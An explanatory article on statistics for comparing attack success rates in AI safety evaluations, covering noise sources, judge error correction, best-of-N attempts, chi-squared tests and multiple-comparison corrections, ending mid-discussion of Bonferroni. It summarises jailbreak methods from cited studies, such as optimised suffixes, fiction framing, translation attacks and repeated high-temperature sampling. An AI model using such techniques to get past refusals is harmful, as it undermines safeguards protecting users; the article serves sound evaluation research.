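# Testing whether attack success rates differ: chi-squared tests, effect sizes and small samples in AI safety evaluation

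## What is compared, and where chance enters

A safety evaluation of a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, measures how often the model does something it should refuse to do. Evaluators send it harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email or a letter of false accusations, and count how many it complies with. The attack success rate is that count divided by the number of requests. Developers and outside researchers use these rates to compare a new model with an old one, or a model with and without a safeguard. But a rate based on a few dozen requests varies by chance, and so does the difference between two such rates. Statistical tests calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

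Researchers in this field seldom run statistical tests. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate. Even that figure overstates the use of tests, because it counts measures such as precision and recall, which describe how well a classifier sorts its cases but don't show whether a result could be due to chance.

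### From a prompt to a rate

Each data point starts with a prompt, either a plain harmful request or one that the evaluator has reworded or disguised to get past the model's refusals. The model answers, and a judge labels the answer as a successful or failed attack. The judge may be a person, another language model with written instructions, or a rule as crude as counting every answer that contains no phrase from a list of refusals as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. The attack success rate is the average of these values. The labels leave out much of the detail in the answers, since a vague answer and a complete set of instructions can both receive a 1.

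Four invented models, each with 50 prompts and one answer per prompt, serve as the running example.

| Model | Prompts | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| B | 50 | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| C | 50 | 12 | 38 | 24% |
| D | 50 | 7 | 43 | 14% |

B's rate is half of A's, and it is tempting to call B the safer model and stop there.

The numbers are made up, but their size is ordinary. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One of the attacks appends an optimised string of characters to the request. According to one of their three judges, it succeeded on 9 of the 50 requests against Llama 2, 14 against Qwen3 and 17 against Vicuna. They add that they do not claim statistical significance for the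 differences they report, a caveat most papers leave out.

### Where chance enters

If the evaluation of model A were run again, the count would probably not be 18. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two reasons for this. Prediction noise comes from the answers, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can refuse a prompt on one run and fully answer it on the next. Data noise comes from the prompts. The 50 in the set are one of many equally suitable selections, and another selection might have contained more or fewer requests that A complies with.

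Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the answers change. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models under 20 settings each, combining four temperatures (which control how random the choice of words is) with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels under different settings. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next word, so the answers should in principle be identical, but 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label from seed to seed. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to an inconsistent judge.

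These figures may not apply to other evaluations, for two reasons. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial compliance, full compliance), so some of the changes would not have turned a failed attack into a successful one. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may or may not be steadier.

Larsen's data also illustrate the other source of chance, the selection of prompts. He sorted the prompts into twelve categories by keyword, and requests for copyrighted text had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. A set of 50 prompts that happened to include ten such requests would probably show a higher attack success rate than a set with none, even for the same model.

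Judge error is different because it may not average out. If a judge mistakes one model's harmless answers for compliance more often than another's, the false gap remains even after ten thousand prompts, and no significance test corrects for it. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems with the same true rate of 50% score 46% and 60% on average.

### These prompts, or prompts like these

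Data noise matters if the evaluator wants to know how often model A would comply with prompts like these 50, but not if the question is only how often it complies with these particular prompts. The natural estimate is 36% in both cases, but the uncertainty around it can be very different.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues named the two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those in the set. They were writing about tests with right and wrong answers, but the distinction applies directly to attack success rates. The prompt population is the wider range of prompts that the tested prompts are meant to represent.

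A little arithmetic shows where the uncertainty parts company. Wang splits the variance of a result (the average squared distance from the mean) as follows:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

For a label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the total variance is p(1 − p). Model A's rate is 36%, so its total is 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. We can't tell from the count of 18 out of 50 how the 0.23 divides between the two parts. Two extreme versions of model A show why this matters.

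If A's answers never vary, 18 of the prompts always succeed and the other 32 never do. Prediction variance is then zero, and repeating the evaluation with the same prompts gives 18 successes again, so A's rate on these prompts is 36% with no uncertainty. If every prompt instead has the same 36% chance of success, data variance is zero and the whole 0.23 is prediction variance. A repeat with the same prompts could then easily give 15 or 21 successes.

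For the prompt population, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is the square root of 0.23/50, or 6.8 percentage points, in both versions of A. For the 50 tested prompts, it is zero in the first version and 6.8 points in the second. Real models fall somewhere between these two versions.

Two models can therefore differ clearly on the tested prompts without differing clearly on the population behind them. Suppose C and D, with 12 and 7 successes on 50 prompts, always give the same answers when a prompt is repeated. C will then comply with five more of these requests than D on every repetition. But if each model's 50 prompts were a separate random draw from the population, chance in the draw alone would produce a gap of that size fairly often. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap (defined below) runs from C complying 5 points less often than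 D to C complying 25 points more often. Wang gives a starker example, in which two models correctly answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions, with no randomness in their answers. The second model is certainly ahead on those questions but is not reliably better, because the choice of questions alone gives such a count a standard deviation of about 5.

The same thing happens with real models. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, compares language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, because they allow for the selection of the questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark measure but not on the generalized one. The summary also has a practical point about the textbook formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by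 the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, just as it would for the version of model A whose answers never vary. (Mixed models, a kind of regression that NIST recommends, can narrow the generalized intervals at the price of more assumptions.)

Sometimes only the tested prompts matter. Wang's example is a driving-theory test whose questions are public. A developer checking whether a patch has closed 50 known holes is in the same position, and can ignore data noise. Most published comparisons, though, are meant to apply beyond the prompts tested. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim, that one set of attacks succeeded more often than another in the experiment as run, from an inferential claim, which generalises from the experiment to a population. "A complied with 18 of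 these prompts and B with 9" is descriptive and needs no statistical test. "A complies with harmful requests more often than B" is inferential, so it requires a population that one can describe and prompts that represent it.

### The vocabulary of a test

Comparing A with B is enough to introduce the standard terms. The calculations treat each model's 50 prompts as a separate random sample from the same prompt population.

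The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that A and B have the same true success rate, so the gap between 36% and 18% is due entirely to chance.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test hold. Under the null hypothesis, the best guess at the common rate is 27%, because A and B together had 27 successes in 100 prompts. Two models with that true rate would rarely get equal counts, and the difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.4. The actual difference is 9, about two standard deviations from zero, which the chi-squared test converts into a p-value of about 0.04.

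The significance level is a cut-off for the p-value, usually 0.05, and a result at or below it counts as "statistically significant". The difference between A and B is significant at 0.05 but would not be at 0.01. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the cut-off is part of a study's design, fixed before the data arrive, whereas the p-value is a result. In the long run, someone who applies the 0.05 cut-off to many pairs of truly equal models, with every assumption met, will declare a difference in about 5% of them.

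An effect size measures how large the difference is. The simplest one here is the risk difference, 36% minus 18%, or 18 percentage points.

A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. For A against B, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 35 percentage points. If we tested every possible true gap, not only zero, the interval would contain those with a p-value above 0.05. Zero falls just outside, which fits a p-value just under 0.05, while true gaps of 2 and 34 points are both compatible with the data. Over many valid applications of this procedure, 95% of the intervals contain the true value, but as Greenland and colleagues stress, this does not give any single interval a 95% chance of containing it.

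The p-value is calculated on the assumption that A and B are equally safe, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that there is a 4% probability that they are. If A and B were the same model under two names, an unlucky run could still produce 18 successes against 9 and a p-value of 0.04, even though the probability that they are equally safe would be 1. A small p-value also does not show that the null hypothesis is the assumption that failed. Greenland and colleagues point out that the p-value may be small because of a breach of the study protocol, or because someone looked through several comparisons and presented this one for its small p-value.

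The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference, because it depends on the number of prompts as well. Had A and B each faced 500 prompts, with 180 and 90 successes, the gap would still be 18 points but the p-value would be below one in a billion. Nor does a large p-value show that two models are much the same, though many readers would take it that way. Comparing A with C, which had 18 and 12 successes, gives a p-value of about 0.19, but the 95% interval runs from A's success rate being 6 points lower than C's to its being 30 points higher, so the data are compatible with both equal and very unequal rates.

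People trained in statistics also make these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of methodology, and found misunderstandings in every group. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Confidence intervals help somewhat. In Fidler's surveys of Australian students, which are part of the review, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

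## Making two rates comparable before testing them

A significance test uses only the counts, so it gives the same p-value of about 0.04 for model A's 18 successes and model B's 9 however those counts were produced. Suppose the evaluator had sampled one answer per prompt from B but three from A, and had counted a prompt as a success if any of A's three answers complied. A could then score twice B's rate while being no more likely to comply on any single try. The low p-value would still be correct, because chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the extra tries would be a better one, and the result would not show which model is safer.

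Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that a comparison of attack success rates must meet to be meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities the two rates estimate be worth comparing. In their analogy, medical researchers compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, and adding patients would not make that comparison meaningful. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately. It fails if the prompts don't represent the requests the evaluator cares about (some sets include prompts that are not really harmful), or if the judge's labels depart from the intended definition of success.

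Checking either condition requires a written statement of what counts as success, which range of requests matters, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts they get. The definition of success has to be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out, for example, that one could define an undesirable answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

### Unequal numbers of attempts

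Despite its name, the attack success rate usually counts requests, not attacks. Evaluators often collect several answers to a request and count it as a success if at least one answer complies. The rate then rises with the number of answers, and the formula is short. Let p be the probability that a single answer complies. One answer fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent answers all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So

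probability of at least one success in K answers = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer has a 1% chance of succeeding, a request succeeds about 60% of the time with 90 answers and 98% of the time with 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested their own attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, against an older one that appends an optimised string to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for the older one. But their attack collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older attack improved its string over 500 steps and then collected a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give the older attack the best of 392 answers too,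 using the strings it had produced during those steps.

They also reran the experiment to see how the settings affected the results. For the 13B model, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% under all settings except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

The success rate for the best of 49 answers can change while the rate for one answer stays the same, as the two extreme versions of model A show. Both have a 36% rate for one answer. If the model's answers never vary, the best-of-49 rate is also 36%. If every prompt has the same 36% chance of success, the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 part of the way from fixed outcomes towards evenly spread chances. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which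 can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

Simply repeating a prompt can therefore rival elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks and, without altering them, collected 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same prompts with one answer each, and 88% for the best of their 17 attacks, which had about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 was released in 2023, so the 83% doesn't show how current models behave, but the formula still applies to any model that sometimes complies.

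Extra attempts can change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story and one that repeatedly rewrites it. With one answer for the story attack and up to 25 for the rewriting attack, the success rates were 32% and 64%, respectively. With at most five answers each, they were 66% and 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where some attacks gain more than others from each additional try.

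*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt succeeds, rather than at least one, which has probability p^K. With five attempts and a 50% chance of success on each, a request has a 97% chance of counting under the "at least one" rule and a 3% chance under the "every attempt" rule. The "at least one" rule is useful when the concern is attackers who can keep trying, while the "every attempt" rule helps measure how reliable an attack is. Either can support a fair comparison if both models are tested with the same rule and the same number of attempts.

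An evaluator cannot correct for unequal attempts afterwards from the totals, because model B's count of 9 out of 50 is consistent with different rates at higher numbers of attempts. If each prompt had the same 18% chance of success on every attempt, B's rate would be 33% with two answers per prompt and 45% with three, which is above A's 36%. If B always gave the same answer to a given prompt, its rate would stay at 18%.

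### Judges that err differently on different models

Suppose that the attempts are equal and every setting matches. The judge can still create a difference. Three quantities determine the rate it reports:

- a, the true success rate, meaning the share of answers that really comply under the intended definition
- TPR, the true positive rate: the share of truly successful attacks that the judge labels as successful
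- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of truly failed attacks that the judge labels as successful

Truly successful attacks make up a share a of the answers, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This is how Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems, both with a true rate of 50%, came to score 60% and 46%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but the mix of false positives and false negatives differs, which overall accuracy doesn't show. On one system the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the expected rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. On the other it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the expected rate is 38% + 8% = 46%.

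With 200 prompts each, the typical counts would be 120 and 92, which give a chi-squared statistic of 7.87 and a p-value of about 0.005 for a difference that does not exist. A larger evaluation makes this false finding more likely. With 50 prompts each, the corresponding counts of 30 and 23 give a p-value of about 0.16, and a careful reader would draw no conclusion.

If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the judge's errors distort the comparison less. The expected gap between the measured rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. Two equally safe models then get equal rates on average, and a real gap shrinks but keeps its direction. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 18 points shows up as about 11. Kaplan (2026) relies on this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* when comparing a model before and after further training, arguing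 that a judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same both times.

That is plausible for a model and a lightly modified copy of it, but less plausible for models from two developers, which may refuse, hedge and ramble in quite different ways. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same model to check whether the difference comes out at zero. This shows how much noise there is, but it cannot detect a judge that treats two different models differently.

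There is good evidence that judges make more mistakes on some target models than on others. In one jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of answering as compliance, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. *MultiBreak* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares automated labels with human ones for five target models. A GPT judge's labels matched the human ones especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. For DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30%.

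The errors can also be very large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the true successes, but only 84% of the answers it flagged were successes, so it overcounted successes by about 17%. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the true successes, and using the worst of them would give less than a tenth of the real rate.

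Here the chat models undercount successful attacks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,442 human-verified samples, found that automated judges considerably overestimate attack success. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Without checking a judge, one can't even assume which direction it errs in.

The formula implies that when a model rarely complies, most of its reported successes can be false. If the true rate is 2%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% reports 6.7% on average, and nearly three-quarters of those successes are false because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones. A difference between two very safe models may therefore be mostly a difference in false positives.

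### When repetition multiplies the judge's mistakes

Each extra answer also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, it has a 39.5% chance of reporting at least one success among 50 failed answers to a request. Nguyen and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, and their experiment suggests how much such errors could matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. The table compares the rates for one answer per request with those for 100.

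| Judge | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check for listed refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer containing none of the listed refusal phrases. Some of the answers were incoherent text that included a few words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%, close to the model judge's 50%. So repeating each request probably did uncover real compliance that a single answer would have missed, though much less than the phrase check suggests.

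The phrase check did even worse on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models it gave a success rate of 96%, against 2.7% for the Qwen3 judge. The team read the 50 selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Still, as Nguyen and colleagues note, a disagreement between judges does not prove that one of them is wrong. They may be applying different definitions of success, such as "did not refuse" and "gave useful help". Measuring how well a judge applies a definition requires stating that definition and having human labels.

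### Correcting for judge error

If TPR and FPR are known, the expected-rate formula can be solved for a:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) and (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) both equal 50%, so the correction removes the false difference. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where imperfect tests cause the same problem.

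In practice nobody knows TPR and FPR exactly. The evaluator has to estimate them by having people label a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, where r is the reported rate, n the number of answers behind it, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of human-labelled successes and failures:

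variance = [r(1 − r)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating the judge's error rates. All three are divided by (TPR − FPR)², so they are larger when the judge is poor.

Correcting the rates makes them much less precise. For the system that scored 60% on 200 prompts, the standard error of the uncorrected rate is 3.5 percentage points. Correcting with known error rates would raise it to 5.8. If the error rates have to be estimated from a separate sample of 100 of the system's answers, labelled by people and half of them successes, it rises to 8.7. If the other system's answers are labelled and its rate corrected in the same way, the corrected difference is zero, with a 95% interval from about −24 to +24 points. The uncorrected interval ran from about 4 to 24 points, even though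 there is no true difference. The correction removes the false finding, but the evaluator still knows very little about which system is safer.

Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and using them for both saves work, but it can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example that uses answers to biology exam questions rather than attacks, though the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction increased the error, and the interval excluded the true difference.

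The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to reduce noise, got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. With a judge this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator with the nicest result.

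It may be better not to use the judge at all. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, testing whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They adjust the limit for the judge's errors and leave the reported rate unchanged. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a true limit of 25% becomes 45% on the judge's scale. They then lower the adjusted limit to allow for sampling error and for uncertainty about the true and false positive rates.

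Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when this beats a test on the human labels alone. For a model with a true failure rate of 15%, the judge just described fails the condition, so the human-labelled sample alone gives the more powerful test, however many thousands of answers the judge labels. The judge would be worth using if its FPR were 5%. This analysis assumes that the human labels are correct, though they acknowledge that people often disagree about what is harmful.

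### What to hold equal and what to log

To compare two models, evaluators should collect the same number of answers per prompt from each. They should also use the same rule for deciding from those answers whether the attack succeeded, and the same rule for stopping early. They should log every answer in order with its label, so that they can recompute the rate for any smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work were not enough for a reanalysis. An evaluation of an attack also needs a baseline in which the unchanged requests get as many attempts as the attack does.

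Settings include the temperature, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the maximum length of an answer, and whether the model reasons before answering. Reasoning can make a large difference. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

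An evaluator who wants to compare two models as users encounter them may prefer each model's default settings to identical ones. Nguyen and colleagues also used different settings, running Qwen3 at a lower temperature than the other two models. When settings differ, the result describes each model together with its settings, and evaluators should state this in the report.

The same version of the judge should score both sets of attacks, with the same instructions and success threshold. Ideally, that judge did not help construct the attacks, because a search can optimise for its judge's scores rather than for real success. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that their Qwen3 judge also guided some of the attacks it later scored.

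A judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, so the evaluator has to measure its accuracy separately for each model. This means having people label a random sample of each model's answers, preferably without knowing which model wrote them, and reporting TPR and FPR per model with confidence intervals. Fiedler also recommends an interval for the difference in TPR − FPR between models. If that interval excludes zero, assuming shared error rates is unjustified, but an interval that includes zero does not show that the rates are the same. Small samples are a particular problem for TPR, because a model that rarely complies produces few true successes on which to test the judge. Models A to D produced only 200 answers in total, so it is easier to have people label all of them.

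## The chi-squared test, step by step

Suppose that people have labelled all 200 answers from models A to D, and that each model answered its own random draw of 50 prompts, once per prompt. (In practice, models usually share their prompts, which requires a different test.) A had 18 successes and B had 9. This difference could still be due to chance, though no longer to judge error or unequal numbers of attempts. The usual test for such counts is Pearson's chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those we would expect if all four models had the same true success rate.

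### From counts to a p-value

The counts go into a contingency table with a row for each model and a column for each outcome. The numbers in brackets are the expected counts.

| Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 (13.5) | 32 (36.5) | 50 |
| B | 9 (13.5) | 41 (36.5) | 50 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

At A and B's combined rate of 27%, 50 prompts would give 13.5 successes. As a general rule,

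expected count = row total × column total / grand total

Each cell then contributes

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Squaring stops A's surplus and B's shortfall from cancelling out. Dividing by the expected count allows for the fact that large counts vary more than small ones. Here every cell is 4.5 away from its expected count. The success cells contribute 20.25/13.5 = 1.50 each and the failure cells 20.25/36.5 = 0.555 each, so

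chi-squared = 1.50 + 1.50 + 0.555 + 0.555 = 4.11

The p-value for a statistic of 4.11 depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the row and column totals are fixed. This table has one degree of freedom, because A's 18 successes and the totals determine the other three cells. A larger table has (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). With one degree of freedom, 4.11 gives a p-value of 0.043, and any statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

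Pearson introduced the test in 1900, but he counted three degrees of freedom for a table like this one. Fisher (1922), in *On the interpretation of χ2 from contingency tables*, describes the problem this caused for Greenwood and Yule in their 1915 study of inoculation against typhoid and cholera. When they compared the two attack rates directly, differences that looked unremarkable in the chi-squared test seemed much less likely to be due to chance. Fisher's correction to one degree of freedom removed the conflict. The correction matters a good deal for A and B, whose p-value would be 0.25 under the old rule. In 1934 Yates wrote in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test* that almost everyone accepted the corrected test for tables with large counts.

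### Why the chi-squared distribution fits

Take a single model with a known true rate p and n prompts. If it has d more successes than expected, it has d fewer failures, and the two contributions combine neatly:

d²/(np) + d²/(n(1 − p)) = d²/(np(1 − p))

The denominator on the right is the variance of the number of successes, so the statistic is the square of how many standard deviations the observed count is from the expected count. A sum of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the square of a standard normal variable has, by definition, a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In *Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation*, Benhamou and Melot (2018) extend this to more categories. One of their proofs adds the categories one at a time, and each new category adds an independent squared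 normal variable and therefore one degree of freedom.

With A and B we have to estimate the common rate, but the result is again a squared normal variable. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

z = (0.36 − 0.18) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.18/0.0888 = 2.03

The square of the unrounded z is the chi-squared statistic, 4.11, so the two tests always give the same p-value. Squaring loses the direction of the difference, so the statistic would also be 4.11 if B had the 18 successes and A the 9.

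The fit is only approximate because counts are whole numbers and the chi-squared curve is smooth. If the 27 successes were split 17 and 10 instead of 18 and 9, the statistic would be 2.49 and the p-value would rise from 0.043 to 0.115. No split of 27 gives a p-value between those two. Smaller counts make these gaps wider, so textbooks usually require an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. Gurvich and Naumova (2025), in *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test*, note that some sources require 10 and that neither number seems to have a mathematical justification. The smallest expected count for A and B is 13.5, which meets both thresholds. Fisher's exact test is one alternative for smaller counts.

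### What may go into the table

The cells must hold raw counts. An evaluator who enters the percentages instead, 36 and 64 for A and 18 and 82 for B, gets a statistic of 8.22 and a p-value of 0.004. The statistic has doubled because the table now describes 100 prompts per model, twice the actual number. With 500 prompts per model and the same rates, entering percentages would understate the statistic, giving 8.22 instead of 41.1.

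Gurvich and Naumova prove that multiplying every cell by a constant multiplies chi-squared by the same constant, which they regard as a defect in the test. In one of their examples, a table with cells of 22, 18, 18 and 22 gives a statistic of 0.8, and the same table multiplied by 1,000 gives 800. They argue that the rows are equally proportional or disproportional in both tables, so a sensible test should lead to the same conclusion for both.

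This objection is not convincing if the larger table holds real observations, because 22,000 successes against 18,000 are far better evidence about the true rates than 22 against 18. A statistic that ignored the sample size would be an effect size, such as Cramér's V. But the example does show why units matter, because a table of percentages or of counts in thousands gives the test the wrong sample size.

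The observations must also be independent, and each must appear in exactly one cell. Suppose the evaluator had collected three answers to every prompt and entered 150 results per model. If the three answers to each prompt always had the same outcome, every count would triple and the statistic would rise from 4.11 to 12.3, although the extra answers added no information.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether four ways of phrasing coding requests lead language models to write code with different types of security flaw, and reports a chi-squared of 239.37 with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value assumes independent observations, but the study used the same 1,126 requests for all four phrasings and for five models, and one program can contain several flaws. A statistic that large may well still reflect a real effect.

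### Four models at once

The test works the same way with more rows. Models A to D together had 46 successes on 200 prompts, a rate of 23%, so if all four true rates were equal, we would expect 11.5 successes and 38.5 failures for each model. Each model's contribution in this table is the sum over its two cells.

| Model | Successful attacks | Expected | Contribution | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
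| A | 18 | 11.5 | 4.77 | +2.52 |
| B | 9 | 11.5 | 0.71 | −0.97 |
| C | 12 | 11.5 | 0.03 | +0.19 |
| D | 7 | 11.5 | 2.29 | −1.75 |

The contributions sum to 7.79. With (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom, the cut-off at the 0.05 significance level is 7.81 and the p-value is about 0.051.

Which side of 0.05 this p-value falls on means little, because it can depend on a single debatable label. If one more of A's answers had been labeled as complying, the statistic would have been 9.21 and the p-value 0.027.

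The null hypothesis of this overall test is that all four models have the same true rate. It can be false in many ways. For example, one model may differ from the rest, the models may split into two pairs with different rates, or all four may differ. Because the test is sensitive to all these patterns, it is less sensitive to any particular one than a test designed for it. This is why comparing A with B can give a p-value of 0.043 while the overall test gives 0.051.

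McHugh, introducing the test with clinical research in mind, recommends it partly because it can show which categories account for a difference. The overall statistic doesn't show this, but the individual cells do. An adjusted residual is the distance between a cell's observed and expected counts, divided by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

adjusted residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share))

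A's row holds 25% of the prompts and the success column holds 23% of the outcomes, so A's adjusted residual for successes is 6.5/√(11.5 × 0.75 × 0.77), or 2.52. Its adjusted residual for failures is −2.52. If the null hypothesis is true, each adjusted residual is roughly standard normal and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In this table, only A's residuals fall outside that range.

In a table with two columns, the residual is also the z-statistic for comparing one model with all the others pooled. A's rate is 36%, compared with 19% for the others pooled (28 successes on 150 prompts), and the p-value is 0.012. A's rate therefore looks high compared with the rest of the group, but this comparison does not show that it is higher than C's in particular.

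### Six pairs of models

Most readers will want to know which models differ from each other. Four models make six pairs, and each pair gets its own chi-squared test. The last three columns contain corrected p-values.

| Pair | Chi-squared | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 6.45 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A and B | 4.11 | 0.043 | 0.256 | 0.213 | 0.128 |
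| A and C | 1.71 | 0.190 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.304 |
| C and D | 1.62 | 0.203 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.304 |
| B and C | 0.54 | 0.461 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.554 |
| B and D | 0.30 | 0.585 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.585 |

Without correction, two pairs are significant at 0.05. But six tests give chance six opportunities. If all four models were equally safe, at least one pair would still come out significant about 20% of the time. (For six independent tests it would be 26%, but these tests share models.)

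Bonferroni's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set, or family, of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so six tests, each at a level of 0.05/6, have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive, whether or not the tests are independent.

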